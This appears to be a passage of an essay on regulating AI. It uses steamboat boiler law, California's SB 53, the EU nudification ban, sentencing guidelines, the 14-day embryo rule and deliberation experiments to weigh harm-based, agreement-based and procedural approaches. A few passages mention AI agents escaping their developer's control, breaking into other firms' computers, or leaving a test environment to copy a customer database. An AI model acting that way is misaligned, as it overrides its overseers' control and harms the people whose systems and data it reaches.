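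After more disasters, Congress passed a stricter act in August 1852. Inspectors now had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. This is fairly safe because water, unlike steam, hardly expands when a weak boiler gives way. Congress set a limit of 110 pounds per square inch for a boiler of standard size and thickness. The inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke their licences, and the president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the system. Senator Robert Stockton of New Jersey objected that a man could hardly be said to own property that a federal officer controlled, but most of his colleagues evidently thought that boiler explosions concerned more people than the owner.

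Historians disagree about how many lives this saved. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1995) uses new data on explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers. It finds that the 1852 Act cut explosions dramatically at first, while the 1838 Act had no such effect. But the risk per person for each mile travelled had been falling steadily since the beginning. Total deaths can rise even as this risk falls, if travel grows faster than deaths. The study suggests that the government's research and its spreading of the results may have done more for safety than its rules did, though the two effects are hard to separate because inspectors in the 1850s had the benefit of the research.

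The worst explosion came while the 1852 Act was in force. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, legally limited to 376 people, blew up near Memphis with more than 2,000 on board. More than 1,100 died, most of them Union soldiers returning home from Confederate prisons. A mechanic had patched one of the boat's boilers a few days earlier. This explosion heavily affects any comparison of total deaths before and after 1852.

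### Catastrophic risk in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The law addresses one type of harm, catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

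The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour. The model might give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activities of the federal government and falls in share prices do not count.

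The first figure counts serious injuries as well as deaths, though Brookings summarises it as more than fifty deaths. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would therefore meet it. An earlier draft set the figure at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. No theory explains why 50 is right, but companies need some number to plan around. The words "single incident" may matter more than the number. An AI agent that stole $20,000 from each of 60,000 pensioners would take $1.2 billion, but if a court treated each theft as a separate incident, none would come near the financial threshold.

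SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The law does not itself make it an offence to cause a catastrophe, although ordinary criminal and liability law still applies.

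The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The 1838 steamboat law had a similar weakness, because inspectors had to approve boilers without a standard for a safe one. But a Californian developer has to publish its promises, and the state can penalise it for breaking them.

Senator Scott Wiener's earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests before release and held developers responsible for harm, as The Hill recounts, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 1047 and the new bill were both meant to prevent catastrophes, and they differed mainly in what companies would have to do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that the state Senate passed an early version of the new bill by 37 votes to 0. Lawmakers later narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, dropping independent audits, cutting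 the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

SB 53 covered about five to eight companies, by Brookings' count. Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, though the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, remained opposed. Legislators could vote for it whether they feared AI or hoped it would transform medicine, and *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) presents the law as good for both innovation and public safety. People already agreed that a biological attack would be terrible but disagreed over who should pay to prevent one, and supporters won enough agreement on that by asking for less. New York and Illinois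 have since passed similar laws.

### The European ban on nudification apps

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic fake nude. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July regulation that amended the AI Act, describes these images as sexual violence and abuse, mainly against women. It bans selling or using AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. The rule on adults doesn't cover cartoonish pictures or medical images that patients have agreed to.

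The baseline here is consent, so the same picture can be legal or illegal depending on whether the person shown agreed to it. For pictures that are already intimate, legislators added a second baseline, the original picture. Changing the background of a nude photograph does not break this rule, but making the photograph more revealing does.

A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to produce the banned material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works and the provider has not installed adequate safeguards. Calling a product a fashion tool therefore does not protect a company if customers can easily use it to generate nude images of strangers. Users are liable only if they set out to make the banned material, so a customer who uses the same product to design posters has not broken the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide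 turnover.

Victims of these apps suffer something close to what Shklar meant by cruelty, and politicians with very different hopes for AI could recognise it. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) reports that the ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and that 57 members of the European Parliament pushed for it. Parliament adopted its first position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to a European Union press release. The final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures*.

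Those votes are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because members were voting on a whole package that also postponed the Act's high-risk rules. Of the two members who steered it through Parliament, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, talked mostly about cutting red tape, while Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said he was proud of the ban on tools meant to humiliate and degrade women. In Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban*, the Greens' negotiator welcomed the ban but otherwise saw the package as an attempt to weaken the rules. The conservative ECR Group complained that the package did too little to simplify them.

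Combining an agreed prohibition with disputed changes in one package can help the disputed changes pass. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that the package reduced the information providers must enter in a public database when they decide that their own system is not high-risk.

The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on December 2, 2026. That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The only one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. Green members of Parliament, who want tougher enforcement, commissioned the research, and one day is too short to judge a ban. But site owners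 are harder to fine when they are abroad or anonymous. Officials have also asked Apple, Google and Meta, which are much easier to find, how they stop such apps from spreading through their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

### A firm that replaces its clerks

Hardly anyone notices the baseline in a rule about boilers, because almost everyone measures the harm of being scalded against not being scalded. When the possible harm is lost work, people disagree mainly about which baseline to use.

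Suppose a furniture wholesaler pays 60 clerks $40,000 a year each to take orders and chase late deliveries, then replaces them with software. One clerk is unemployed for six months and then takes a warehouse job at $31,000.

A legislator might judge harm by comparing the worker's position with what the law entitled her to. By that standard, the firm has not harmed her if it gave her proper notice and paid everything it owed her. Mill took a similar view of competitive examinations, where he thought the losers had no right to be spared their loss unless the winner used force or fraud. Regulators would then only need to enforce employment contracts and existing labour law.

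Another legislator might compare her position with what it would have been if the firm had kept its clerks. Over two years she would have earned $80,000, and she actually earned $46,500, so she lost $33,500 before any severance pay or benefits. But a rival with similar software might have driven the firm out of business after a year. She would then have earned $40,000 in the first year and, after the same six months without work, $15,500 in the second, so the firm's decision would have cost her only $9,000. Economists could at least look for evidence about which outcome is more likely. On this baseline, the natural remedy is compensation.

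Someone who shares Tasioulas's or Pope Leo's view of work would also count the loss of skill, colleagues and a useful role as harm. If the state paid the clerk the full $33,500, she would lose no income but, on this view, could still be badly off, and the remedy might be to limit how many clerks a firm may replace. A 61-year-old colleague who has hated the job for years might take the same payment and think the firm had done him a favour. A legislator who regards clerical work as drudgery would agree, and might even think that a rule to preserve such jobs harms the people who do them. To choose between these views, legislators have to decide what work is for, which is the type of question harm-based regulation was meant to avoid.

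Loss of skills raises the same difficulty, although it can also lead to ordinary injury. A radiologist who reads scans with AI for ten years may get worse at reading them alone. Patients can suffer if the software sometimes fails, so a hospital can reasonably require regular practice without it. But if the software never fails, anyone who still objects to the loss must think the skill is worth keeping for its own sake. Similarly, whether relying on a chatbot to write letters is harmful dependence or just like relying on a calculator depends on what one thinks people should be able to do for themselves.

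Concentrated power can be harmful before anybody abuses it. If three companies supplied AI to nearly every employer and their prices kept falling, a competition official who looked only at prices would find no harm, but Shklar's followers might. *Putting Public Cruelty First* (Invernizzi, 2026) argues that cruelty becomes a political problem where institutions entrench an imbalance between the weak and the powerful. That is a reason to worry about the three companies, although Shklar was mainly concerned with governments. Someone would still have to weigh the fear of companies that have hurt no one against cheap services that many people like.

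### Harms that nobody has listed

Even when people agree that something is an injury, they may be slow to recognise it in law. Steamboat passengers waited 36 years after the explosions of 1816 for a law with technical standards. An app called DeepNude was undressing women in photographs in 2019, but the original AI Act, which the EU passed five years later, did not specifically ban such tools. Both injuries were easy to see and had obvious victims.

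Harms spread thinly across many people are harder to notice. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly rejects one claim in 200, at an average cost of $300. If two million people each make a claim, 10,000 of them lose $3 million in total. Few would hire a lawyer over $300, and each may think the mistake was a one-off. Slow harms can also be hard to measure. If a generation of pupils learns to write with chatbots and writes worse at 30, researchers will need to compare them with similar people who learned without chatbots, and by then there may be few.

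A list can also leave out a new kind of accident. If a widely used model made the same mistake in its structural advice to hundreds of engineers, and a bridge collapsed and killed 80 people as a result, the death toll would be well above the casualty figure in SB 53. But the collapse would fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, because the model had not helped with a weapon, done something that would be a crime if a person did it, or evaded anyone's control.

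Legislators can sometimes act before anyone is harmed. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks, though nobody had died in one when it passed. It helped that people could easily imagine the injury. The harm from superintelligence is much harder to imagine, and even experts disagree about what it would look like.

### Is a floor enough?

Defenders of harm-based rules can accept most of this. They may say that a short list of agreed harms is only a minimum, which lets legislators act while people go on arguing about work, skill and power. The losing side can usually tolerate such rules because they forbid little that it wanted to do. The rules need not be complacent either. Hall's *Complacent and Conservative?* defends Shklar's liberalism against critics on the left who consider it complacent, and argues that attention to cruelty and intimidation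 can lead people to improve the lives of the weak.

The case for governing AI through rules against harm, without first agreeing on its purpose, is convincing for bioweapons and fake nudes. It is less convincing for what AI is used for by default, because rules against harm let whoever moves first choose among the uses they permit. Congress protected young children's online privacy in 1998, but advertising still became the default purpose of search engines and social networks. Clerical work could similarly disappear from a whole industry without anyone breaking a rule.

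A law that sets minimum protections can also prevent stricter ones. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted from 2025 onwards that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. One statewide rule is easier for companies to follow, but cities cannot adopt stricter protections even if their residents want them.

The list also depends on whose injuries legislators recognise. After 1852 an inspector could stop a steamboat from carrying passengers because its boiler was weak, but not because it was taking enslaved people to be sold in New Orleans. That trade was the kind of cruelty Shklar put first, and its victims had no vote. Congress would probably not have protected them even if it had started by declaring what steamboats were for.

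## Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

Legislators who can't agree on what counts as harm can sometimes still agree on what to do. The two legislators who backed requiring a judge to sign every sentence had unrelated reasons, and neither had to persuade the other. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that well-functioning legal systems often rely on agreements like this, in which people accept a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without agreeing on a fundamental principle.

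### From the abstract to the particular

Sunstein observes that when people disagree on an abstraction, they move to a more particular question. Suppose a city council is arguing about face recognition. The councillors will never agree on whether privacy matters more than security, and they also disagree about whether police may scan everyone who enters a stadium. But they all agree that officers may not arrest a person based only on a software match. A civil libertarian worries that an innocent person will be jailed, and a retired detective worries that the real thief will get away in the meantime. They can adopt the rule, give as their reason that matches are sometimes wrong, and decide about stadiums later. Detroit's police accepted a similar rule in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom officers had arrested in 2020 after a false match.

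Sunstein thinks such agreements make a society more stable and let people with different convictions show each other respect. A councillor who later loses the vote on stadiums has less reason to resist, because the council has not declared her whole view of liberty mistaken. The political scientist Charles Lindblom went further and treated agreement on a policy as the test of whether it was good.

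John Rawls used the idea of an overlapping consensus to explain how a government could be legitimate among citizens of many faiths. It also lets people keep their own reasons. A Catholic who believes that forced faith is worthless and a secular liberal who believes that people should run their own lives can both endorse freedom of religion. Rawls expected people to hold such a shared principle out of moral conviction and to build a constitution on it, but they might still disagree about whether a baker can refuse to make a cake for a gay wedding. Sunstein's councillors, by contrast, have settled a case and may share no principle.

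Agreement on a rule's wording can look like agreement on how to decide cases. Americans who all support the US Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" disagree about whether it rules out the death penalty. A rule that no state may execute anyone for a crime committed at 17 does settle a case, and people can support it for different reasons. Asking people to decide a specific case shows which kind of agreement they have reached, because those who agree only on the wording may quote the same sentence and reach opposite answers.

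### Starting from past sentences

The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 created a commission to write guidelines for US federal judges, who until then could choose from very broad ranges of penalties without explaining their choices. The Act named four purposes of punishment (just punishment, deterrence, keeping dangerous people locked up, and rehabilitation) but did not rank them. After nine years of bipartisan compromise, Congress had agreed on the wording and left the commissioners to work out how it applied to particular kinds of cases.

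When the U.S. Sentencing Commission wrote its guidelines, some people urged it to put "just deserts" first and match each sentence to the offender's blame and the harm done. Others wanted whatever sentences best prevented crime. The two views can conflict. If a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old commit the same robbery, they deserve much the same punishment, but the younger man is more likely to rob again. The Commission's original explanation, reprinted in its *Historical Introduction to the Guidelines Manual* (2025), calls this a "philosophical problem". The commissioners decided they did not need to solve it, because in most cases the two philosophies lead to the same or similar sentences.

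They began with the sentences judges had already given. Their staff analysed detailed data from 10,000 presentence reports, which probation officers prepare on convicted defendants, and further data on more than 100,000 sentences. For each type of crime, they worked out the average prison term an offender was likely to serve and used it to help set a number called the base offence level. They then measured how much time judges had added or taken off for particular facts, such as the presence of a gun, and converted those differences into levels too. A table converts the total level and the offender's criminal record into a range of months.

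In recent editions of the manual, for example, robbery starts at level 20. Robbing a bank adds 2 levels and brandishing a gun adds 5, and a first offender at level 27 faces 70 to 87 months. A judge who thinks punishment should fit the wrong done can accept the five levels because terrifying a cashier with a gun is a worse wrong, while one who cares about preventing crime can accept them because armed robbers are more dangerous or because the longer sentence may deter others from bringing guns.

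The commissioners argued that both camps might respect distinctions that judges and legislators had drawn over many years. People who want offenders to get the punishment they deserve may admit that they can't say exactly how many months a robbery deserves, and people who want to control crime may admit that they lack the data to say how many months would prevent the next one. The commissioners had earlier tried to build a system that counted every harm an offender had actually done, but it required quadratic roots, and they dropped it as too complex for courts to use.

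The guidelines took effect in November 1987, although lower courts resisted them until the Supreme Court upheld the commission in 1989. Since 2005 judges have been required to consult them but not to follow them. Although the guidelines started from past averages, time served increased. The typical federal offender sentenced in 1984 served just under 25 months, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2004 review, and one sentenced in 2002 could expect to serve almost 50. Congress had abolished parole and imposed mandatory minimum sentences, and the commissioners had raised penalties for many crimes.

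### Fourteen days

The British government faced a disagreement that seemed even harder to resolve by compromise. In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born after fertilisation in a laboratory, and scientists soon wanted to do research on human embryos. Some people thought an embryo was a person from conception, and others thought it was a cluster of cells. In 1982 ministers appointed a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock.

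The committee's 1984 report did not say when a person begins. Its members thought the answer depended partly on moral judgement, so they asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. They recommended allowing scientists to do embryo research under licence, but forbidding anyone to keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

At about that time the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks the axis of the future body. Until then the embryo can still split into identical twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. The committee had other dates to choose from. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. But members thought only a precise limit would reassure the public, and an inspector can count 14 days from the date on a laboratory record without taking a view about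 the soul.

Three committee members opposed any research on embryos. Four more opposed creating embryos specifically for research, which the committee recommended allowing by nine votes to seven. Parliament took six years to act. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned the research, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to permit research within the 14-day limit, and Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to license it. Around a dozen other countries later wrote the same limit into their laws.

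For about 25 years the limit stopped hardly any experiments, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In May 2016 teams at Rockefeller University and the University of Cambridge reported that they had grown human embryos for 12 or 13 days and had stopped because of the limit. The embryos had kept organising themselves without any tissue from a mother.

Scientists now had reason to want a later limit. Some miscarriages and birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks, when embryos are very hard to study. After about 28 days, researchers can use tissue that women have donated after terminations. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of forbidden experiments and called for public discussion. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and the British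 authority backed the same limit in 2024. The authority can only advise, because Parliament would have to amend the Act to change the limit.

The rule let Parliament decide while the dispute over moral status went on, and opponents of embryo research kept campaigning through ordinary channels. It also gave patients and scientists a clear law for decades. But it faced little pressure for most of that time, so the fact that it lasted is weaker evidence of its success than it seems.

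### Who would support incident reporting?

In 2021 the researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people working on AI policy use Sunstein's idea. The field was roughly split between people worried about harm that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions, and people worried about far more capable systems that many expected to be decades away. Stix and Maas feared that politicians would treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups. They thought both camps could support the same norms for publishing research that others might misuse, the first to protect vulnerable people from abuse and the second to make researchers more cautious before AI became more dangerous.

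They called such agreements a stopgap, and warned that a sloppy one might settle on a phrase like "responsible AI development" that commits nobody to anything. The camps kept arguing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Timnit Gebru, a critic of large language models, and three co-authors replied that the letter distracted from harm that companies were already doing. The division between near and distant problems has since become much less useful, because in 2026 the same few companies make both the chatbots that people worry about now and the agents that have broken into other firms' computers.

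People can still agree on specific rules, such as incident reporting, without agreeing on the reasons for them. California's SB 53 already requires incident reporting, and people who want quite different things from AI can each find a reason to support a law like that.

| | Wants AI to | Supports incident reporting because |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer researcher | Find drugs faster | Hospitals may abandon useful tools if companies hide failures |
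| Warehouse union official | Leave her members' jobs alone | Reports give her evidence to bargain with |
| Campaigner who fears losing control of AI | Become no more powerful than it is now | Near misses may reveal a danger before a disaster does |
| Investor | Make money | One careless company could ruin the whole industry's reputation |

Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and copies another firm's customer database. All four people want the developer to report it within days, and a legislator can write that rule without asking them why.

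If an AI assistant reads contracts so well that a law firm dismisses 30 paralegals, the union official might call that an incident, and the investor would call it a success. The four might also disagree about what should happen to a report after a company sends it. American pilots have sent confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally does not use them to punish the pilots, which gives them a reason to be honest. The investor would like the same arrangement for AI, but the campaigner would want to read the reports. A legislator who wants all four votes also has to find an arrangement they all accept, such as publishing a summary without the company's name.

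### Paris and Manchester

Several governments and companies signed the Paris Call on November 9, 2026. They want AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", according to the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It does not list the United States or China.

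Developers promised in a single sentence to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". If an evaluator asks for three weeks with a new model, and the company offers one week because that is its existing practice, each can quote that sentence to support its position.

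The signatories recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". All four people in the table could sign that, but none could use it to make a company report anything. The promise on shutdowns is more definite. Developers committed to mechanisms that can halt the models they control, including during training and internal use, and an inspector could ask to see such a mechanism work. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks enforcement power.

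Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails. The first is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. American and Chinese officials could both accept this as long as "we" was left undefined. Another is that the public should be confident that AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine". This comes close to naming a purpose, but it gives no guidance on advertising, companionship or war.

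Burnham also wants developers to be "quick to report incidents". The same announcement describes a British cybersecurity bill that would make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours. An official could check whether a report met that deadline without having a theory of AI.

The Compact could still become more specific, because the government's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. Vague phrases have been useful in constitutions, where judges gradually give them meaning by deciding cases. Nobody has that job under the Paris Call, although its signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating models.

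Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. If he is right, a narrow rule may be easier to agree on than a statement of values. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not need to agree on what AI is for or who should rule Taiwan. The agreement is weak in that neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping its word, but shared reasons would not fix that.

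### Whose past practice?

People who agree to start from existing practice may carry on something unjust. Averaging past sentences smooths out the differences between judges but keeps whatever most of them had in common. Before the guidelines, judges often gave fraudsters and embezzlers probation while treating thieves who had taken similar amounts more harshly. The commissioners noticed this and deliberately made prison or some other confinement more likely for white-collar crime. They could not derive that change from the averages, so they needed a view about which past differences were unfair, even if half of them defended the change as deserved punishment and the other half as deterrence.

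Race is a harder test of the sentencing guidelines. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in Federal Sentencing Today*, a chapter of its 2004 review, found that the gap between the average sentences of white and minority offenders was relatively small before the guidelines. The gap between Black offenders and other groups widened after the guidelines took effect, peaking in the mid-1990s. This evidence does not fit a simple account in which the guidelines preserved old prejudice. The chapter attributes most of the differences between groups to the seriousness of the crimes and offenders' criminal records, and little or none to discrimination by judges. But a significant part of the gap for Black offenders came from the cocaine laws.

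In 1986 Congress set mandatory minimum sentences that treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder, and the commissioners built this ratio into their own table. More than 80% of crack defendants were Black. In 1995 the commissioners proposed treating equal weights of the two drugs alike, but Congress rejected the change and reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 only in 2010 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2015). The injustice came mostly from a recent decision of Congress that the guidelines carried forward, not from the averages. The guidelines also made the injustice easier to find, because they listed nearly everything that was supposed to affect a sentence and researchers could then look for other influences.

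Software that learns from past decisions can have a similar fault, with no list that anyone can inspect. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after its engineers found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. A council that agreed to let software copy its best officials would also be agreeing to let it copy their unnoticed biases.

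### When the facts change

MPs who supported the 14-day limit in 1990 did not have to find out how far they disagreed, but the 2016 experiments gave them and their successors a reason to. For someone who accepted 14 days because an embryo can no longer split into twins after that, better laboratory techniques are no argument for moving the limit. Someone concerned about the nervous system might accept 17 days but not 28. Someone who saw the limit as a fair bargain between people who would never agree might feel that scientists break it by asking for more as soon as they can use it, or might be content to strike a new one. Agreement on the limit did not settle which of these reasons should decide whether to extend it.

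The 14-day rule is even less help with embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells. In 2023 several laboratories made models that resembled human embryos up to about 14 days old. No sperm had fertilised an egg, so there was no first day to count from. To write a voluntary code for the models in 2024, British scientists and lawyers had to ask what the 14-day rule had been meant to protect.

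A defender of such agreements can answer that a principle might have worked no better. If Warnock's committee had insisted on one in 1984, it would probably have failed to agree, or Parliament would have rejected the result. Narrow rules also let people change their minds without giving up a whole philosophy. This is a good reply when some body has the authority to reopen the question, as Parliament does. It is weaker for international rules on AI, because bringing every government back to negotiate may take longer than the technology takes to change.

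An agreement on a rule can break down when the software performs well, as easily as it can after a scandal. The two legislators who voted to require a judge's signature on every sentence had different reasons, but the difference did not matter while the software made mistakes. Suppose that after ten years its sentences are more consistent than any judge's and appeal courts almost never find a fault. The legislators now disagree about the rule, though neither has changed their mind about anything except the software. The one who distrusted it no longer sees the need for the signature and votes to drop it. Her colleague, who thinks that only a citizen may punish another, votes to keep it.

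## Fair procedures in place of shared goals

When the two legislators vote on whether to keep the judge's signature, one of them will lose. Suppose the loser is the man who thinks only a citizen may punish another. He has no reason of his own to support machine sentencing, because he objects to the practice itself. If he obeys the new law anyway, and not only because he fears the police, he probably thinks the legislature had the right to decide. On a procedural approach, a rule gets its authority from how people made it, so it can bind people who reject its aim.

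### Why the loser might obey

John Rawls used gambling to illustrate the simplest case of a fair procedure. If people freely join an honest game, any division of the money at the end is fair, because there is no other standard for who should have won. In a criminal trial there is another standard, whether the defendant committed the crime, and a careful jury can still get that wrong. To a legislator who loses a vote, the result looks like a wrong verdict, so he needs a reason to accept a law he thinks is mistaken.

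Rawls thought governments use power legitimately when they follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. A law passed under such a constitution can be unjust and still bind people, as long as the injustice isn't too great.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron relies less on what citizens could endorse and starts from the fact that people often need a common decision even though they disagree about what it should be. A majority vote gives each person's opinion equal weight without requiring anyone to pretend to agree. Waldron distrusts courts that strike down laws to protect rights, because people disagree about rights too. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, so giving them the decision mostly changes who votes.

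The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Real discussions have to end, so he treats a majority decision as provisional. The minority accepts it for now because it can keep trying to persuade the others. If a government pushed machine sentencing through overnight, without hearing from defence lawyers, its majority would not be enough for Habermas.

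### Three groups, three purposes

President Trump's January 2025 order listed three reasons for pursuing AI dominance (human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security) but did not rank them. Suppose a country votes on how to rank similar purposes, and its citizens fall into three groups of equal size.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Growth | Security | Flourishing |
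| Group B | Security | Flourishing | Growth |
| Group C | Flourishing | Growth | Security |

Growth beats security with the votes of groups A and C, security beats flourishing with the votes of A and B, and flourishing beats growth with the votes of B and C. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the country as a whole has no consistent ranking even though each group does. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

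Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner, because the purpose left out of the first round always wins. If growth first faces security, for example, growth wins that round and then loses to flourishing. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help either, because all three purposes get the same score.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. If a voting method always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options using only how people rank those two, then it must let one voter dictate the result.

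Circles are not inevitable, though. If a large number of voters ranked three options at random, about 9% of elections would have no option that beat both others, and real voters' rankings are less random. The circle also disappears if everyone agrees that one option is not the worst. Suppose group C now ranks security above growth. Security then beats both other options, although each group still has a different favourite. So people may not need to agree on a purpose before voting, only on roughly how the choices relate to each other. In 2013 the political scientist Christian List and colleagues reported that discussion had moved participants' rankings in this direction, mainly on subjects they had thought little about beforehand.

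### Letting people talk first

Ireland discussed one of its most divisive questions before voting on it. In 2016 and 2017 a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen people and a judge heard experts and campaigners on the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and recommended changing it. In the referendum of May 2018, 66.4% of voters agreed. The main campaign against the change conceded the next morning. Its members had not changed their minds about when life begins, but they accepted the result and said they would fight the legislation that followed.

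Anthropic trains its AI models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to have about 1,000 Americans write another one. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on each other's by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software then grouped people who voted alike, found two groups, and picked out the statements both supported.

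About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, people found them equally helpful and harmless, and the public's model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. Drawing on this exercise, Anthropic later added a principle about disability to the constitution for its commercial models.

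This method, known as Collective Constitutional AI, worked by leaving out statements that divided participants. Some wanted AI to put the common good before individual rights and others wanted the reverse, and neither statement made the list. Participants voted on each other's statements without discussing them, and the company decided how to use the result.

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published the "Habermas Machine", a system through which people respond to each other's views using a language model. Five people each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. Software combined the predicted rankings by a voting method and showed the group the winning statement. Participants criticised it, and the first model wrote a revised version.

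More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. When trained human mediators also wrote statements, participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, which didn't happen when people only read each other's opinions. A trial with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population gave similar results. The voting method can break a circle by discarding the narrowest majority, but the majorities among the three groups above are all equal, so none is the narrowest.

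The participants never spoke to one another, so the process differed from what Habermas had in mind. Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that the rankings show the machine found wording people liked, but not whether people had reasoned their way to common ground or had just accepted a sentence vague enough for everybody.

### Polite machines

Other researchers have suggested that language models could speak for people missing from a discussion, or simulate a whole assembly. Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index to test whether groups of models reason together as citizens do. Participants rate a list of arguments and rank several policies, before and after they talk. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings of the arguments and another between their policy rankings. If the two correlations are 0.8 and 0.2, the gap is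 0.6. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap, so this pair would score −0.2, while a pair with a gap of 0.1 would score 0.8. Two opponents can score well if they disagree about policy roughly as much as about the arguments.

Flechtner ran 1,980 trials with groups of five AI agents, built on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The topics came from twelve real citizens' assemblies. In 1,320 of the trials the agents debated for two rounds, and in the other 660 they answered the survey twice without debating. The debates were about as courteous and well argued as human ones. They scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of discussion quality, compared with 2.98 for people at a European deliberative poll.

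But the index rose by only about 0.03 when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The agents gained most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their scores fell on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala and health care reform in Switzerland, where people's values conflict more. They also started with about a third of the diversity of a human group and moved slightly further apart as they talked, while people moved closer together.

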